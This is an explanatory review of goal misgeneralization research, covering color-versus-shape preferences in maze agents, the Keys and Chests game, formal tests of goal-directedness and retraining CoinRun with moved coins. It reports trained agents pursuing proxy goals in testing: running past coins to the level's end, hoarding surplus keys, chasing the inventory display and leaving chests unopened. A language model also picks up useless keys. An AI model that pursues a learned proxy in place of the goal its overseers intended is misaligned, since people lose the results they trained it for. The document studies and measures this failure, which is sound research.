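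Ramanauskas and Şimşek relate these differences to work by D'Amour and colleagues, who found that machine learning models retrained with a new seed can score equally well on ordinary tests but behave differently out of distribution. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that large AI models could have similar outliers, but acknowledge that training hundreds of copies of a frontier model to find out isn't feasible. Their experiments can't show how likely such outliers are, and they note that the small maze may be too uniform for agents to learn meaningful generalizations.

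The white gem matched the training goal's color exactly, while the yellow line matched its shape and two of its three color channels. Agent-439 was the only highly capable agent that strongly preferred the gem. So even in this study, an exact color match rarely outweighed the right shape when the line's color differed in only one channel.

### Mazes in which shape usually wins

Brown and Young found that shape usually had more influence than color. They trained 298 agents to reach either one object or two in turn, with 3 million steps per object. The 12 possible objects combined three colors (red, blue and black) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). In part of the study, the training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that gave no reward.

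They tested each agent on every pair from a set of 24 objects, which included green objects and two new shapes. That makes 276 pairs, with 100 episodes for each. To summarize an agent's choices, they gave each object an Elo score, a kind of rating best known from chess. The difference between two scores predicts how often the agent will reach one object before the other:

$$P(A \text{ before } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

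Leaving out near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the agent's preference in 89.7% of the pairs not used to fit them. No set of scores could match all the choices of an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, so the high accuracy means that the agent's preferences were mostly consistent, though not necessarily right.

Which feature the agent followed depended on the particular color and shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. An agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Crosses had the most influence on agents' choices, and black had the least. The maze walls were also black, so shape was more useful than color for identifying a black object.

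An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly valued blue and diamonds. When two consecutive goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned to value new features less. For instance, agents trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but they valued crosses much less than agents trained only on the red cross. Evidently, a goal that already works well enough can keep an agent from learning one that better matches the current reward.

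### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young's latent policy gradient method predicts these preferences from the training goals, without observing the agent's choices. It represents an agent by ten hidden numbers, $w$, and an object by a list, $\phi$, that marks its color and shape. The object's value to the agent is $\phi \cdot Sw$, where the table $S$ sets how strongly the agent learns each feature and how much learning one affects another. All agents share the same $S$, which the researchers fit to the observed choices. The method then simulates training by repeatedly adjusting $w$ to make the simulated agent more likely to reach its goal, with a bonus for randomness that stops the value from growing without limit. If an agent has two training stages, the second simulation starts from the final $w$ of the first.

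If $w$ starts at zero and there is no distractor, training on a goal $g$ gives any other object $o$ a value equal to this fraction of the goal's own value:

$$\frac{\phi_o \cdot SS^{T}\phi_g}{\phi_g \cdot SS^{T}\phi_g}$$

The fraction measures how similarly the network treats the two objects. With the published values of $S$, an agent trained on a red cross should value a blue cross 63% as much as its goal and a red plus 29% as much, so it should prefer the object with the same shape. With the same learning rates, an agent trained on a red diamond should value a blue diamond 42% as much as its goal and a red plus 73% as much, so it should prefer the object with the same color.

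The full method picked the preferred object 87.7% of the time when the researchers counted episodes in which the agent reached neither object, and 79.0% when they considered only the relative preference between the two. The 79.0% is more comparable to the 89.7% for Elo scores, which also predict choices between two objects. The training history therefore predicts the agent's choices well, but less accurately than its other choices do. A version that used only the last training goal scored 71.7%. One that ignored the order of the goals scored 78.6%, so the order mattered only slightly overall.

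The equations also suggest that an agent could learn to rely on shape if the training mazes contained a distractor with the goal's color but a different shape, because following the color would no longer reliably earn the reward. In the simulation, training with this distractor pushes the agent more strongly toward shape than toward color.

### Why the studies disagree

Image recognition research has found no universal preference for color or shape. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett et al., 2017) found that image networks with different random seeds strongly preferred shape to color, although the strength of this preference fluctuated during training in some of them. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (Feinman and Lake, 2018) showed that a simple convolutional network can learn a preference for shape from six examples of each of eight kinds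 of object. By contrast, in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh et al., 2021), every network design tested strongly preferred color when several features of simple synthetic images were equally useful for the task.

The maze experiments differ in several ways that could affect which feature wins:

| | Original test | Simplified mazes | Brown and Young's mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze size | 3×3 to 25×25 | 5×5 | 8×8 |
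| Image given to the agent | 64×64 pixels | 64×64 pixels | 128×128 pixels |
| Width of one square | as little as 2–3 pixels | about 13 pixels | 16 pixels |
| Training goals | yellow line | yellow, red or white line | four shapes in red, blue or black |
| Background | textures | textures, black or gray | lighter than the black walls |
| Network | IMPALA | IMPALA | three convolutional layers |
| Agents for each training setup | several | 100 or 512 | 1 |

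The simplest explanation for the original result is the small image size, since an agent can hardly learn the shape of an object that is at most four pixels. But image size can't explain the results in the simplified mazes, where the shapes were clearly visible and most agents trained on textured backgrounds still chose the yellow gem over the red line.

The background may explain more. A red line on a black background is invisible in the green channel. The floor in Brown and Young's maze has to be lighter than black for the walls to be visible. If it is white, red and blue objects both appear in the green channel as dark silhouettes. An agent that had learned the silhouette of a red cross could then recognize a blue cross without learning anything about color. A white floor would therefore favor shape for reasons largely unrelated to the network's design.

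The choice of objects also matters. Brown and Young's claim that shape usually has more influence than color is based on an average over the shapes and colors they tested, and red and blue both had more influence than the diamond. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained only on lines, and nobody has measured how a line's influence compares with that of a cross or a diamond. If it is closer to the diamond's, Brown and Young's results suggest that color would have more influence than shape.

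Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, so any single agent's preference could be due to its random seed. They argue that the many similar training sequences work much like repeated runs, which is reasonable for averages but not for individual agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured the variation between seeds directly, but for very few goals. Neither team tried the other's objects and backgrounds in its own mazes. Training many agents on red crosses and yellow lines, with both black and white floors, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the images and how much from the networks.

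## Keys and Chests

In Keys and Chests, the proxy is a means to the target, whereas in CoinRun and the mazes the proxies were places or visible features that correlated with the target in training. The agent needs keys to open chests, but only opening a chest earns a reward. Researchers can therefore use the game to test whether an agent keeps collecting keys after they stop being useful.

Matthew Barnett proposed the game in September 2019, a few days after Hubinger called for a demonstration of the failure. Koch and colleagues built it from Heist, another Procgen game. In Heist, according to the suite's package description, *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments*, the player has to steal a gem hidden behind locks of three colors, using keys scattered around the level. Keys and Chests is a maze with only two kinds of objects. The agent adds a key to its inventory by walking onto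 it, and the game displays the inventory in the top right corner of the screen. If the agent walks onto a chest while it has at least one key, it opens the chest, uses up one key and earns a reward.

The rules are the same in training and testing, but the training levels have twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels have twice as many keys as chests.

Barnett compared the game to people's appetite for calories, which were scarce for our ancestors and are now plentiful. A reader of the proposal added that sunlight and company, by contrast, used to be plentiful, and that many people now miss them but make little effort to get them. The test levels combine both changes, since keys go from scarce to plentiful and chests from plentiful to scarce. An agent could therefore fail by pursuing keys too much, chests too little, or both.

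### Why every key matters in training

Each opening uses up one key and one chest, so whichever is scarcer limits how many chests the agent can open.

| | Training levels | Test levels |
|---|---|---|
| More numerous object | chests | keys |
| Most chests the agent can open | the number of keys | the number of chests |
| Effect of removing one key | one opening fewer | none |
| Effect of removing one chest | none | one opening fewer |

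Suppose a level starts with $K$ keys and $C$ chests, and the agent has opened $o$ chests and is holding $h$ keys. Picking up another key is useless once the agent has a key for every remaining chest:

$$h \ge C - o$$

Training levels have twice as many chests as keys ($C = 2K$). After opening $o$ chests, the agent holds at most $K - o$ keys and $2K - o$ chests remain, so the remaining chests always outnumber the keys it holds by at least $K$. Every key in a training level is therefore worth picking up, as long as there is time to use it. Test levels have twice as many keys as chests ($K = 2C$), so once the agent has picked up $C$ keys, half of the total, it has enough to open every remaining chest and the other keys are surplus.

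Picking up a key earns no reward, but PPO can still teach an agent to pursue keys because the critic can learn that holding one soon leads to a reward. Keys therefore provide a denser signal than chests, though their advantage is smaller than that of moving right in CoinRun. Every reward in Keys and Chests requires its own key, so during training the agent finds keys sooner than it earns rewards, but not much more often.

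### A proxy that earns nothing by itself

Koch and colleagues point out that their other games had a perfect proxy, meaning that an agent could earn every reward in training by pursuing the proxy alone. In Keys and Chests, an agent that collected keys but avoided chests would earn nothing. A successful agent must also have learned to visit chests, so any mistake lies in how much or when it favors keys over chests.

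The agent received rewards only for opening chests, never for picking up keys, so it had evidence about which mattered. This weakens the objection that training left the goal underspecified. However, the agent never encountered a situation in training where it should have left a key alone, so "open as many chests as possible" and "pick up every key and use it on a chest" led to nearly the same behavior there.

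The shields in DeepMind's Monster Gridworld are a close parallel: the agent kept collecting them after the monsters were gone. *Goal Misgeneralization* explains that when a monster hits a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield disappear. A skilled agent can therefore make further shields useless by clearing the level of monsters. In Keys and Chests, the researchers instead cause the change by altering the levels.

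### What the agent does with spare keys

On the test levels, Koch and colleagues observed the agent going out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys in the inventory display, leaving one or more chests unopened.

The researchers describe the agent's behavioral objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. In a comment on the 2021 forum post, adamShimi suggested "collect all the keys and then open all the chests" instead, and asked whether the agent did open them all when the display didn't distract it. An agent that fits adamShimi's description would open every chest given enough time. The original description is less useful for prediction because "sometimes visiting chests" is compatible with almost any number of openings.

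The agent could also have learned to go to the nearest key, then to the nearest chest, and repeat. One reader of Barnett's proposal expected this from an agent that could see the whole maze. Such an agent would do well both in training and on the test levels. The training rewards therefore didn't force the agent to gather keys first.

### What a detour costs

Koch and colleagues note that collecting surplus keys would reduce the agent's discounted return. With a discount factor of 0.999, the reduction is small. If opening a chest is worth 1, opening it after 5 steps is worth $0.999^5 \approx 0.995$. A 20-step detour for a surplus key would delay the opening to 25 steps and lower its value to $0.999^{25} \approx 0.975$, a loss of about 2%. A delay of about 693 steps would halve the value.

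The costs add up over a level, but leaving chests unopened is still much worse. The following figures are for an invented test level with 5 chests and 10 keys:

| Behavior | Chests opened | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Alternates between keys and chests, opening one chest every 20 steps | 5 | 4.71 |
| Spends 150 steps collecting all the keys, then opens one chest every 10 steps | 5 | 4.18 |
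| Opens three chests as in the first row, then chases the inventory display | 3 | 2.88 |

In this example, collecting all the keys first reduces the discounted reward by about 11%, and leaving two chests unopened reduces it by about 39%. Without discounting, the first two agents would earn the same reward.

Collecting every key is therefore a clear sign of a misplaced preference, but it hardly meets the working definition's requirement that the agent earn little intended reward. The agent loses much of that reward only if it leaves chests unopened, either because it runs out of time or because the display distracts it.

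The high discount factor may also help explain why the agent learned to gather keys first. Delays reduced the discounted reward just as little in training, so PPO gave the agent only a weak incentive to open chests promptly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same 20-step detour would reduce the chest's value by 18%, from 0.951 to 0.778.

### Chasing keys it already has

An agent that heads for the inventory display appears to pursue keys for their own sake, since it passes up chests it could open. But it collects no keys, because the displayed keys are already in its inventory. Armstrong and colleagues' definition requires the agent to succeed at the proxy on the test levels, and the agent doesn't do so in these runs. The rules Langosco's team used for CoinRun would count an agent that got stuck and reached neither target as a capability failure.

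The agent may be misreading the screen. It has no memory, so it can tell whether it has a key only by looking at the display. It must therefore go toward keys in the maze, but go to a chest when it sees keys in the display. In training, the display was empty once the agent had used all its keys. On a test level, the display can be full when the maze has no keys left and only a few chests, a combination that never occurred in training. Mistaking the displayed keys for real ones would be a loss of skill. The lack of memory could also explain why the agent keeps trying to reach them, since it can't remember that it has already tried.

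The agent most plausibly makes this choice because it mistakes the display for more keys and its excessive preference for keys leads it to pursue them instead of a chest. Misreading the screen alone doesn't fully explain the choice, since the agent has keys to use and at least one chest left to open. An agent that had simply lost its skill would be more likely to wander or stop.

Moving the display to another corner would be a useful test. If the agent followed the display, the pictures of keys would be attracting it. If the agent still went to the top right, it might only have learned to go there. Removing the display would be less informative, because the agent's input would no longer show that it had a key to use.

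The definitions in *Goal Misgeneralization* give no simple answer either. The paper provisionally counts a model as capable of a task if it can learn to do it well with much less further training than it would need from scratch. If brief practice on levels with surplus keys taught the agent to ignore the display, then the agent would have been capable of opening the remaining chests all along, even if it had misread the screen. But for its own examples, the paper also requires that the agent score nearly as well as possible on some non-trivial task at test time. Collecting keys might meet that requirement in the runs where the agent gathers them all, but chasing the display doesn't.

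### What the return curves leave open

The published evidence for this game is descriptions of the agent's behavior and curves of its average return during training. Koch and colleagues report that reward was much lower on the test levels than on the training levels. They don't report how often the agent collected surplus keys or chased the display.

The agent's reward might have been lower in testing partly because less was available. Koch and colleagues give the ratio of keys to chests, but not the number of each. Suppose the training levels had 6 keys and 12 chests. If the test levels had 12 keys and 6 chests, the agent could open at most 6 chests in both. But if the test levels had 6 keys and 3 chests, the maximum reward would be half that in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2025 version by using 3 keys and 10 chests in training and 10 keys and 3 chests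 in testing, so the agent can open at most 3 chests in either.

Even with equal maximum rewards, the test levels might be harder because the agent may have to walk farther to find a chest. Training another agent directly on levels with surplus keys would show how much reward an agent can realistically get there. Barnett had suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-coded agents, one that collects keys as well as possible and one that opens chests as well as possible. If the trained agent behaved more like the key collector, that would be strong evidence that it had learned the wrong goal.

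DeepMind's researchers made a similar comparison in Monster Gridworld. They tracked how many shields and apples each agent collected, averaged over 100 episodes of 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, agents trained on longer episodes picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random. The agent trained on 25-step episodes didn't ignore apples in favor of shields, so the researchers placed its goal in the middle of a spectrum between the intended goal and always preferring shields.

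Keys and Chests needs a similar baseline because the agent automatically picks up any key it walks over, and surplus keys may lie on the way to a chest. A fair count would start once the agent had a key for every remaining chest. From then on, a researcher could record how often the agent left the route to a chest to get another key, how many chests it opened, and how long it spent heading for the display. If the agent often turned away from a nearby chest to fetch a more distant key, and reached the key without trouble, a loss of skill couldn't easily explain that preference.

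## A formal test for goal-directed behavior

In all three games, people judged what the agent was pursuing by watching it play and counting outcomes. Langosco and colleagues also proposed a definition of goal-directed behavior that a computer can, in principle, check. It compares two explanations of an agent's path: the agent is pursuing some goal, or it is following a fixed rule that turns each observation into an action.

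The comparison comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). After joining the project, David Krueger suggested using it to define goal misgeneralization. Laurent Orseau then ran the one experiment that checks the definition, following a specification by Langosco and Krueger.

### Agents and devices

Dennett's intentional stance has a counterpart, the physical stance, which predicts what a system will do from how it works. Orseau and colleagues call a system a device if a direct rule from inputs to outputs predicts it better, and an agent if a goal does. They illustrate the difference with three of Dennett's examples:

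- A falling stone is a device. "It wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola, but Newton's laws do.
- A thermostat is a borderline case. "Heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.
- The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is an agent. As a rule it is a huge list of weights, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well.

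The Go network chooses moves without searching ahead, and the CoinRun policy also reacts directly to what it sees. The CoinRun policy can still be an agent by this standard, which depends on which description predicts its behavior more efficiently.

### Two mixtures and a definition

Let $\tau$ be a path through a level, including the actions taken along the way. The definition uses two probabilities of that path:

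$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \eta_{\text{agt}}(R)\,p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d \in \Pi} \eta_{\text{dev}}(d)\,p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mathcal{R}$ and $R$ | the set of candidate reward functions, and one of them |
| $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$ | the prior: how much weight $R$ has before anyone sees the path |
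| $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$ | the probability that something pursuing $R$ takes path $\tau$ |
| $\Pi$ and $d$ | the set of candidate devices, and one of them |
| $\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$ | the prior weight of device $d$ |
| $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)$ | the probability that following rule $d$ produces path $\tau$ |

Each sum is a mixture, a weighted average over many hypotheses. In their ICML slides, Langosco and colleagues describe the agent mixture as the probability of the path if the policy is goal-directed, and the device mixture as its probability if the policy is not. The weights in each mixture add up to 1, so if there are many possible goals, there is little weight for any one of them. This limits how much a goal invented to fit a particular path can add to the agent mixture.

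Under Definition 2.1 of the paper, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over the paths it takes in the test environment. The definition doesn't specify how low the reward must be.

The same quantities can also indicate which goal the policy is pursuing. Given an observed path $\tau$, the probability of each candidate goal $R$ is proportional to $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$. The true behavioral objective can receive the highest probability only if it is in $\mathcal{R}$.

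Calculating $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)$ only requires following the rule, but calculating $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$ requires a model of how something with that goal behaves. Langosco and colleagues mention the maximum entropy model, in which the probability is proportional to $e^{R(\tau)}$, so each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. They also consider training a policy on $R$ and measuring how often it takes the path, but say this is impossible to compute in practice.

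### Four kinds of path in a 20×20 grid

The experiment uses a 20×20 grid with walls, where the only moves are up, down, left and right. The researchers wrote a recipe for each of four kinds of path to imitate the behavior of different policies, rather than training any policies. In the recipes, $g$ is the fixed square where the goal was in the imagined training.

| Kind of path | Where the intended goal is | How the recipe makes the path |
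|---|---|---|
| In distribution | at $g$ | shortest route from a random start to $g$ |
| Goal misgeneralization | at a random square | shortest route from a random start to $g$ |
| Capability failure | at $g$ | random moves for 50 steps; on meeting the one memorized route, follows it to $g$ |
| Robust | at a random square | shortest route from a random start to the intended goal |

The candidate goals in the agent mixture are all the accessible squares and the intended goal, weighted equally. Each candidate reward is 1 on its own square and 0 elsewhere. The hypothetical goal-seeker knows its row and column. It errs with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise makes a best move. Since $\varepsilon$ is unknown, the calculation averages over all values from 0 to 1.

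A device observes much less, only the type of the next square in the direction of its last move (empty, wall, start or goal). Every rule has equal weight, and the calculation again averages over error rates. If a rule can also depend on the direction of the last move, as in the 2018 paper, there are 16 possible situations and $4^{16}$ (about 4.3 billion) deterministic rules.

Orseau's team worked out the average over error rates exactly. For a path of $T$ steps with $m$ errors and a single best move at each step, it is

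$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R) = \frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{m}\,3^m}$$

A flawless 30-step route has a probability of 1/31. With one wrong move, the probability falls to 1/2,790, because the error could be at any of 30 steps and in any of three wrong directions. A goal therefore explains a direct route very well, but the explanation weakens quickly as the number of wrong moves increases.

### What the scores show

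The published scores are negative natural logarithms of the two probabilities, so a lower score means a better explanation. The scores are in nats, and a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. They appear to be for the four example paths that the paper illustrates, one of each kind. The fourth column is the difference between the two scores.

| Path | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Nats in favor of an agent | Published probability of an agent |
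|---|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 15.1 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 15.9 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | −3 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 20.0 | 0.9999 |

If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, a difference of $\Delta$ nats gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$$

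For the misgeneralizing path, $\Delta = 30 - 14.1 = 15.9$, so the path is about 8 million times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture. The reward was also low because the intended goal was somewhere else, so the path meets both conditions of the definition.

For the capability failure, $\Delta = 69 - 72 = -3$, which gives a probability of about 0.047 instead of the published 0.0674. Rounding can explain the gap. If 72 and 69 are rounded to whole numbers, the true difference could be anywhere from 2 to 4 nats, and the probability from 0.12 to 0.018. The published probability corresponds to a difference of 2.63 nats, which is within that range.

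The capability failure's scores are also about what pure chance would produce. Fifty random choices among four moves score $50 \ln 4 \approx 69.3$ nats. No simple rule explains this path, and the device mixture scores only slightly better than the agent mixture. In the 2018 paper, a random walk of 100 steps gave a similar result, with 141.6 nats for the devices and 144.1 for the agents.

The experiment shows that the formula can distinguish a direct route from a random walk. It doesn't show how the formula would perform on a trained policy, which may fail in more orderly ways, such as repeatedly walking into the same wall. The researchers never ran the test on the trained CoinRun, Maze or Keys and Chests agents. They relied on behavioral scoring to argue that those agents kept their skill and pursued a wrong goal.

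### How much the priors matter

In the table, the classification of the misgeneralizing path as an agent is much more secure than the classification of the capability failure as a device. An observer who thought agents 14 times as likely as devices beforehand would classify the capability failure as an agent. To classify the misgeneralizing path as a device, an observer would need to think devices about 8 million times as likely as agents beforehand.

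The set of candidate goals can matter even more. Orseau's team tested a path that headed toward one balloon and then turned toward another. The device mixture scored 64.5 nats, where lower is better. An agent mixture in which each agent keeps a single goal scored 92.1, so the path looked like a device's. When the researchers allowed occasional changes of goal, the agent mixture scored 30.3, much better than the device mixture.

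The 20×20 experiment didn't allow goals to change. That works for the direct routes in that experiment, but it might not work for the 5×5 maze agent, whose choice between the cheese and the corner depends on the layout. If that agent headed for the corner and then turned toward the cheese, a list of single-square goals could make it look less goal-directed than it is.

The choice of devices also matters. The devices in the experiment take only one square as input, so they can't follow most winding routes. Giving them their exact position wouldn't necessarily help, because a rule would then need a separate entry for each square. Under equal weights, such rules do no better than chance on a path that never visits a square twice. They would become competitive only if the observer pooled many paths and learned the entries from them.

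Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. They also find the division into agents and devices somewhat restrictive, since systems of several agents don't fit it naturally.

In the grid, finding the best moves for all of the roughly 400 goals takes little computation. But if each candidate reward in CoinRun required training a policy, 400 candidates with one random seed each would take 12,000 hours of GPU time, at 30 hours per candidate.

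### Whether "move right" is a goal

The CoinRun agent is hard to classify under the definition. It ran through the permeable wall every time, so "move right" describes its behavior better than "go to the wall", but "move right" is also the kind of rule a device follows.

Orseau and colleagues give several similar examples. A system that ran in circles for 25 steps scored 18.0 nats as a device and 37.5 as an agent. Another system followed the walls, and the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn" explained its path better than a goal of avoiding walls did.

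Their formulas can also score a straight walk to the right. Suppose something crosses an open 20×20 grid from the left edge to the right edge in 19 steps. If the candidate goals are all 400 squares, the agent mixture gives the walk a probability of about $\frac{1}{400} \times \frac{1}{20} = \frac{1}{8000}$. For a device that makes the same move $n$ times in the same situation, the formula gives

$$p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \frac{6}{(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)}$$

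With $n = 19$, that is 1/1,540. This treats the first step like the others, although it has no previous move. The device explanation makes the path about five times as likely as the agent explanation does, so the probability of an agent is 0.16. But if the observer considers only four possible goals, one of which is the square where the walk ends, the agent mixture rises to 1/80 for the same path, and the probability of an agent becomes 0.95.

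A real CoinRun level is much harder to cross, because a device needs the right response to each kind of hazard. The goal "get to the far right alive" stays short however many hazards there are, which favors the agent explanation. However, the device rule "press right, and jump when something dangerous is close" is also short. That helps the device explanation if the prior favors short rules, but not if it gives every rule the same weight.

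If the device mixture fit the policy's behavior better than the agent mixture, the CoinRun result would not count as goal misgeneralization under Definition 2.1. It would not be a capability failure either, because the policy crosses the level skillfully. Comparing the mixtures measures goal-directedness, so a skilled habit would be classified the same way as a random walk. This problem didn't arise in the grid experiment, because the only path that wasn't goal-directed was also unskilled.

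Two other definitions avoid the problem by leaving out devices. Armstrong and colleagues require only that the policy behave like a maximizer of some other reward on the test levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* requires that the model's behavior be consistent with some other goal, which the model need not represent internally. "Move right" can qualify under either definition, but an observer has to judge which rewards are reasonable and which merely redescribe what the policy did.

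### Measuring against random behavior

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the devices with a simpler comparison. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is how much better a goal predicts a policy's actions than random guessing does. In a game with a known reward $U$ and $|A|$ possible actions, it is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

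$\pi_\beta$ is a model policy that tends to choose actions leading to more reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of that tendency. The calculation uses whichever $\beta$ best predicts the real policy $\pi$, so an imperfect policy can still count as goal-directed. For example, suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best model assigns that choice an 80% probability. Its average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing at random, so the MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69.

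Fitting $\beta$ also fixes a flaw in the simple maximum entropy model. If the reward for cheese doubles, that model predicts more decisive behavior, so the mouse appears more goal-directed although its behavior hasn't changed. With $\beta$ fitted, MEG stays the same. However, MEG gives a mouse that always avoids the cheese the same score as one that always seeks it, because both behaviors are equally predictable from the reward.

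MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a windy 4×10 grid with a cliff along one side. When they enlarged the goal region, the best policies had lower MEG with respect to the intended reward. More policies reach a large target, so reaching it is weaker evidence that a policy was aiming for it. The CoinRun baseline, an agent that ignores the object, corrects for a similar problem.

A habit of pressing right would probably score well on MEG for a reward that increases toward the right. MEG doesn't compare the goal with a "device" explanation, which involves no goal, so it would not distinguish a goal from a habit. The score also depends heavily on which variables the observer measures. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes.

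MEG also describes behavior only in the environment where it is measured. On ordinary CoinRun levels, "get the coin" and "reach the right end" predict nearly the same moves, so MEG could hardly distinguish them. MacDermott and colleagues cite the goal misgeneralization experiments when discussing this limit. They suggest that true goals may still predict behavior after the environment changes, while spurious ones may not, but leave this to future work.

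Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, also use random policies for comparison. They generate one set of policies at random and another by optimizing randomly chosen rewards, then train a classifier to tell the sets apart. If the classifier gives a policy a 90% probability of coming from the optimized set, its goal-directedness is $0.9/0.1 = 9$. In small random environments with 10 states and 4 actions, the most useful clue was whether the policy took actions that left it in the same state, which goal-directed policies did less. Xu and Rivera also tested the approach on simple Gym games and versions of the language model LLaMA-2.

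### Separating goals from skill and belief

A low score on a goal-directedness measure can mean only that a policy lacks skill. A 2025 measure by Tom Everitt and colleagues accounts for this. According to Rajcic and Søgaard's *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), the method first estimates a system's capabilities in controlled tasks, then compares its actual performance with the best performance those capabilities allow. Everitt's team applied it to language models. For CoinRun, the equivalent would be to measure how reliably the agent can make each kind of jump, then count the coins it could have reached but passed up.

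In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, navigated grids written out as text, and also examined its internal activity. One test resembles Keys and Chests. When the model needed a key to open a door, it always collected the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key.

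In another grid, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key, but with about 100 pairs of runs, a gap that small could be due to chance.

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small networks that decode information from the model's activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Such evidence can help show whether an agent is wrong about where something is or is simply not pursuing it. For example, it might show whether the Keys and Chests agent mistakes the keys in its inventory display for keys it can collect.

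Brown and Young's scores for the objects in their mazes depend on a property they call Boltzmann-rationality, which means that the odds of choosing one object over another multiply. If an agent prefers A to B by 3 to 1, and B to C by 3 to 1, it should prefer A to C by 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Their agents came close to this pattern, but a simple attraction to certain colors and shapes could also produce it, so this test doesn't distinguish a goal from a reflex either.

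### Whether an objective measure is possible

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, because the result always depends on how the observer models the system and its possible goals. They ask whether a mouse that goes to a piece of cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. In CoinRun, it is similarly unclear whether the agent's goal is to move right, reach the end or touch the wall. Rajcic and Søgaard also show that the calculations become intractable when two mice respond to each other's choices.

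Orseau and colleagues had already accepted much of this. They call their definition relative and say explicitly that the probability it produces is an observer's. For a particular result, it is more useful to ask whether reasonable observers would reach different verdicts. They would have to disagree by a factor of millions to do so for the misgeneralizing path in the grid, while choosing a different list of goals is enough for a straight walk to the right.

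### Applying the measures to the games

None of these papers calculates its measure for the trained CoinRun, Maze or Keys and Chests agents. *The Reasons that Agents Act* comes closest, applying its formal test of intention to published descriptions of CoinRun agents. The test was designed for systems that adapt almost optimally whenever their environment changes, which the paper acknowledges the CoinRun agents may not do. A full version would also need to check many combinations of outcomes, which the paper calls infeasible. And because an episode ends when the agent touches the coin, researchers can't observe what it does afterward.

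The code for the altered levels is public, so anyone can run other policies in them. A limited version of the test could compare a few explanations of a trained agent's behavior, such as that it seeks the coin, seeks the right-hand end of the level, or presses right except near hazards. Researchers could fit each explanation to some of the agent's recorded runs and see which best predicts its moves in the rest. Levels that require a detour to the left would help to distinguish the last two.

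## Changing the training levels to prevent the failure

The CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level because the coin was always there during training. The most direct remedy is to add training levels with the coin somewhere else. The number of levels needed varies a lot between tasks, and later researchers looked for ways to give a few such levels more influence on training.

### Moving a few coins

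Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of their training levels. When just 2% of levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents ran past the coin to the end much less often, and larger shares reduced this further. The paper shows the rates only as a graph. In a comment on the forum post by jbkjr and Langosco, adamShimi put the drop at a factor of three.

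About a third of the failures therefore remained, but the correction is large given how little extra reward the agents could gain from it. In the test by Armstrong and colleagues, the standard agent hit the coin in 59% of random-coin levels while heading for the end. If 2% of training levels have a random coin, such an agent loses 41% of the reward in those levels, or about 0.8% of its total reward.

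adamShimi also noticed that capability failures became more frequent as the share of random coins rose. One possible reason, adamShimi suggested, is that a few random coins teach the agent to do something more complicated than running right before it is competent enough to do it. The measurement may also have played a part. Langosco's team counted capability failures on the training levels, where the coin was "typically" at the end. If those levels included each agent's own share of random coins, they became harder as the share grew. Testing every agent on the same ordinary levels would separate the two explanations.

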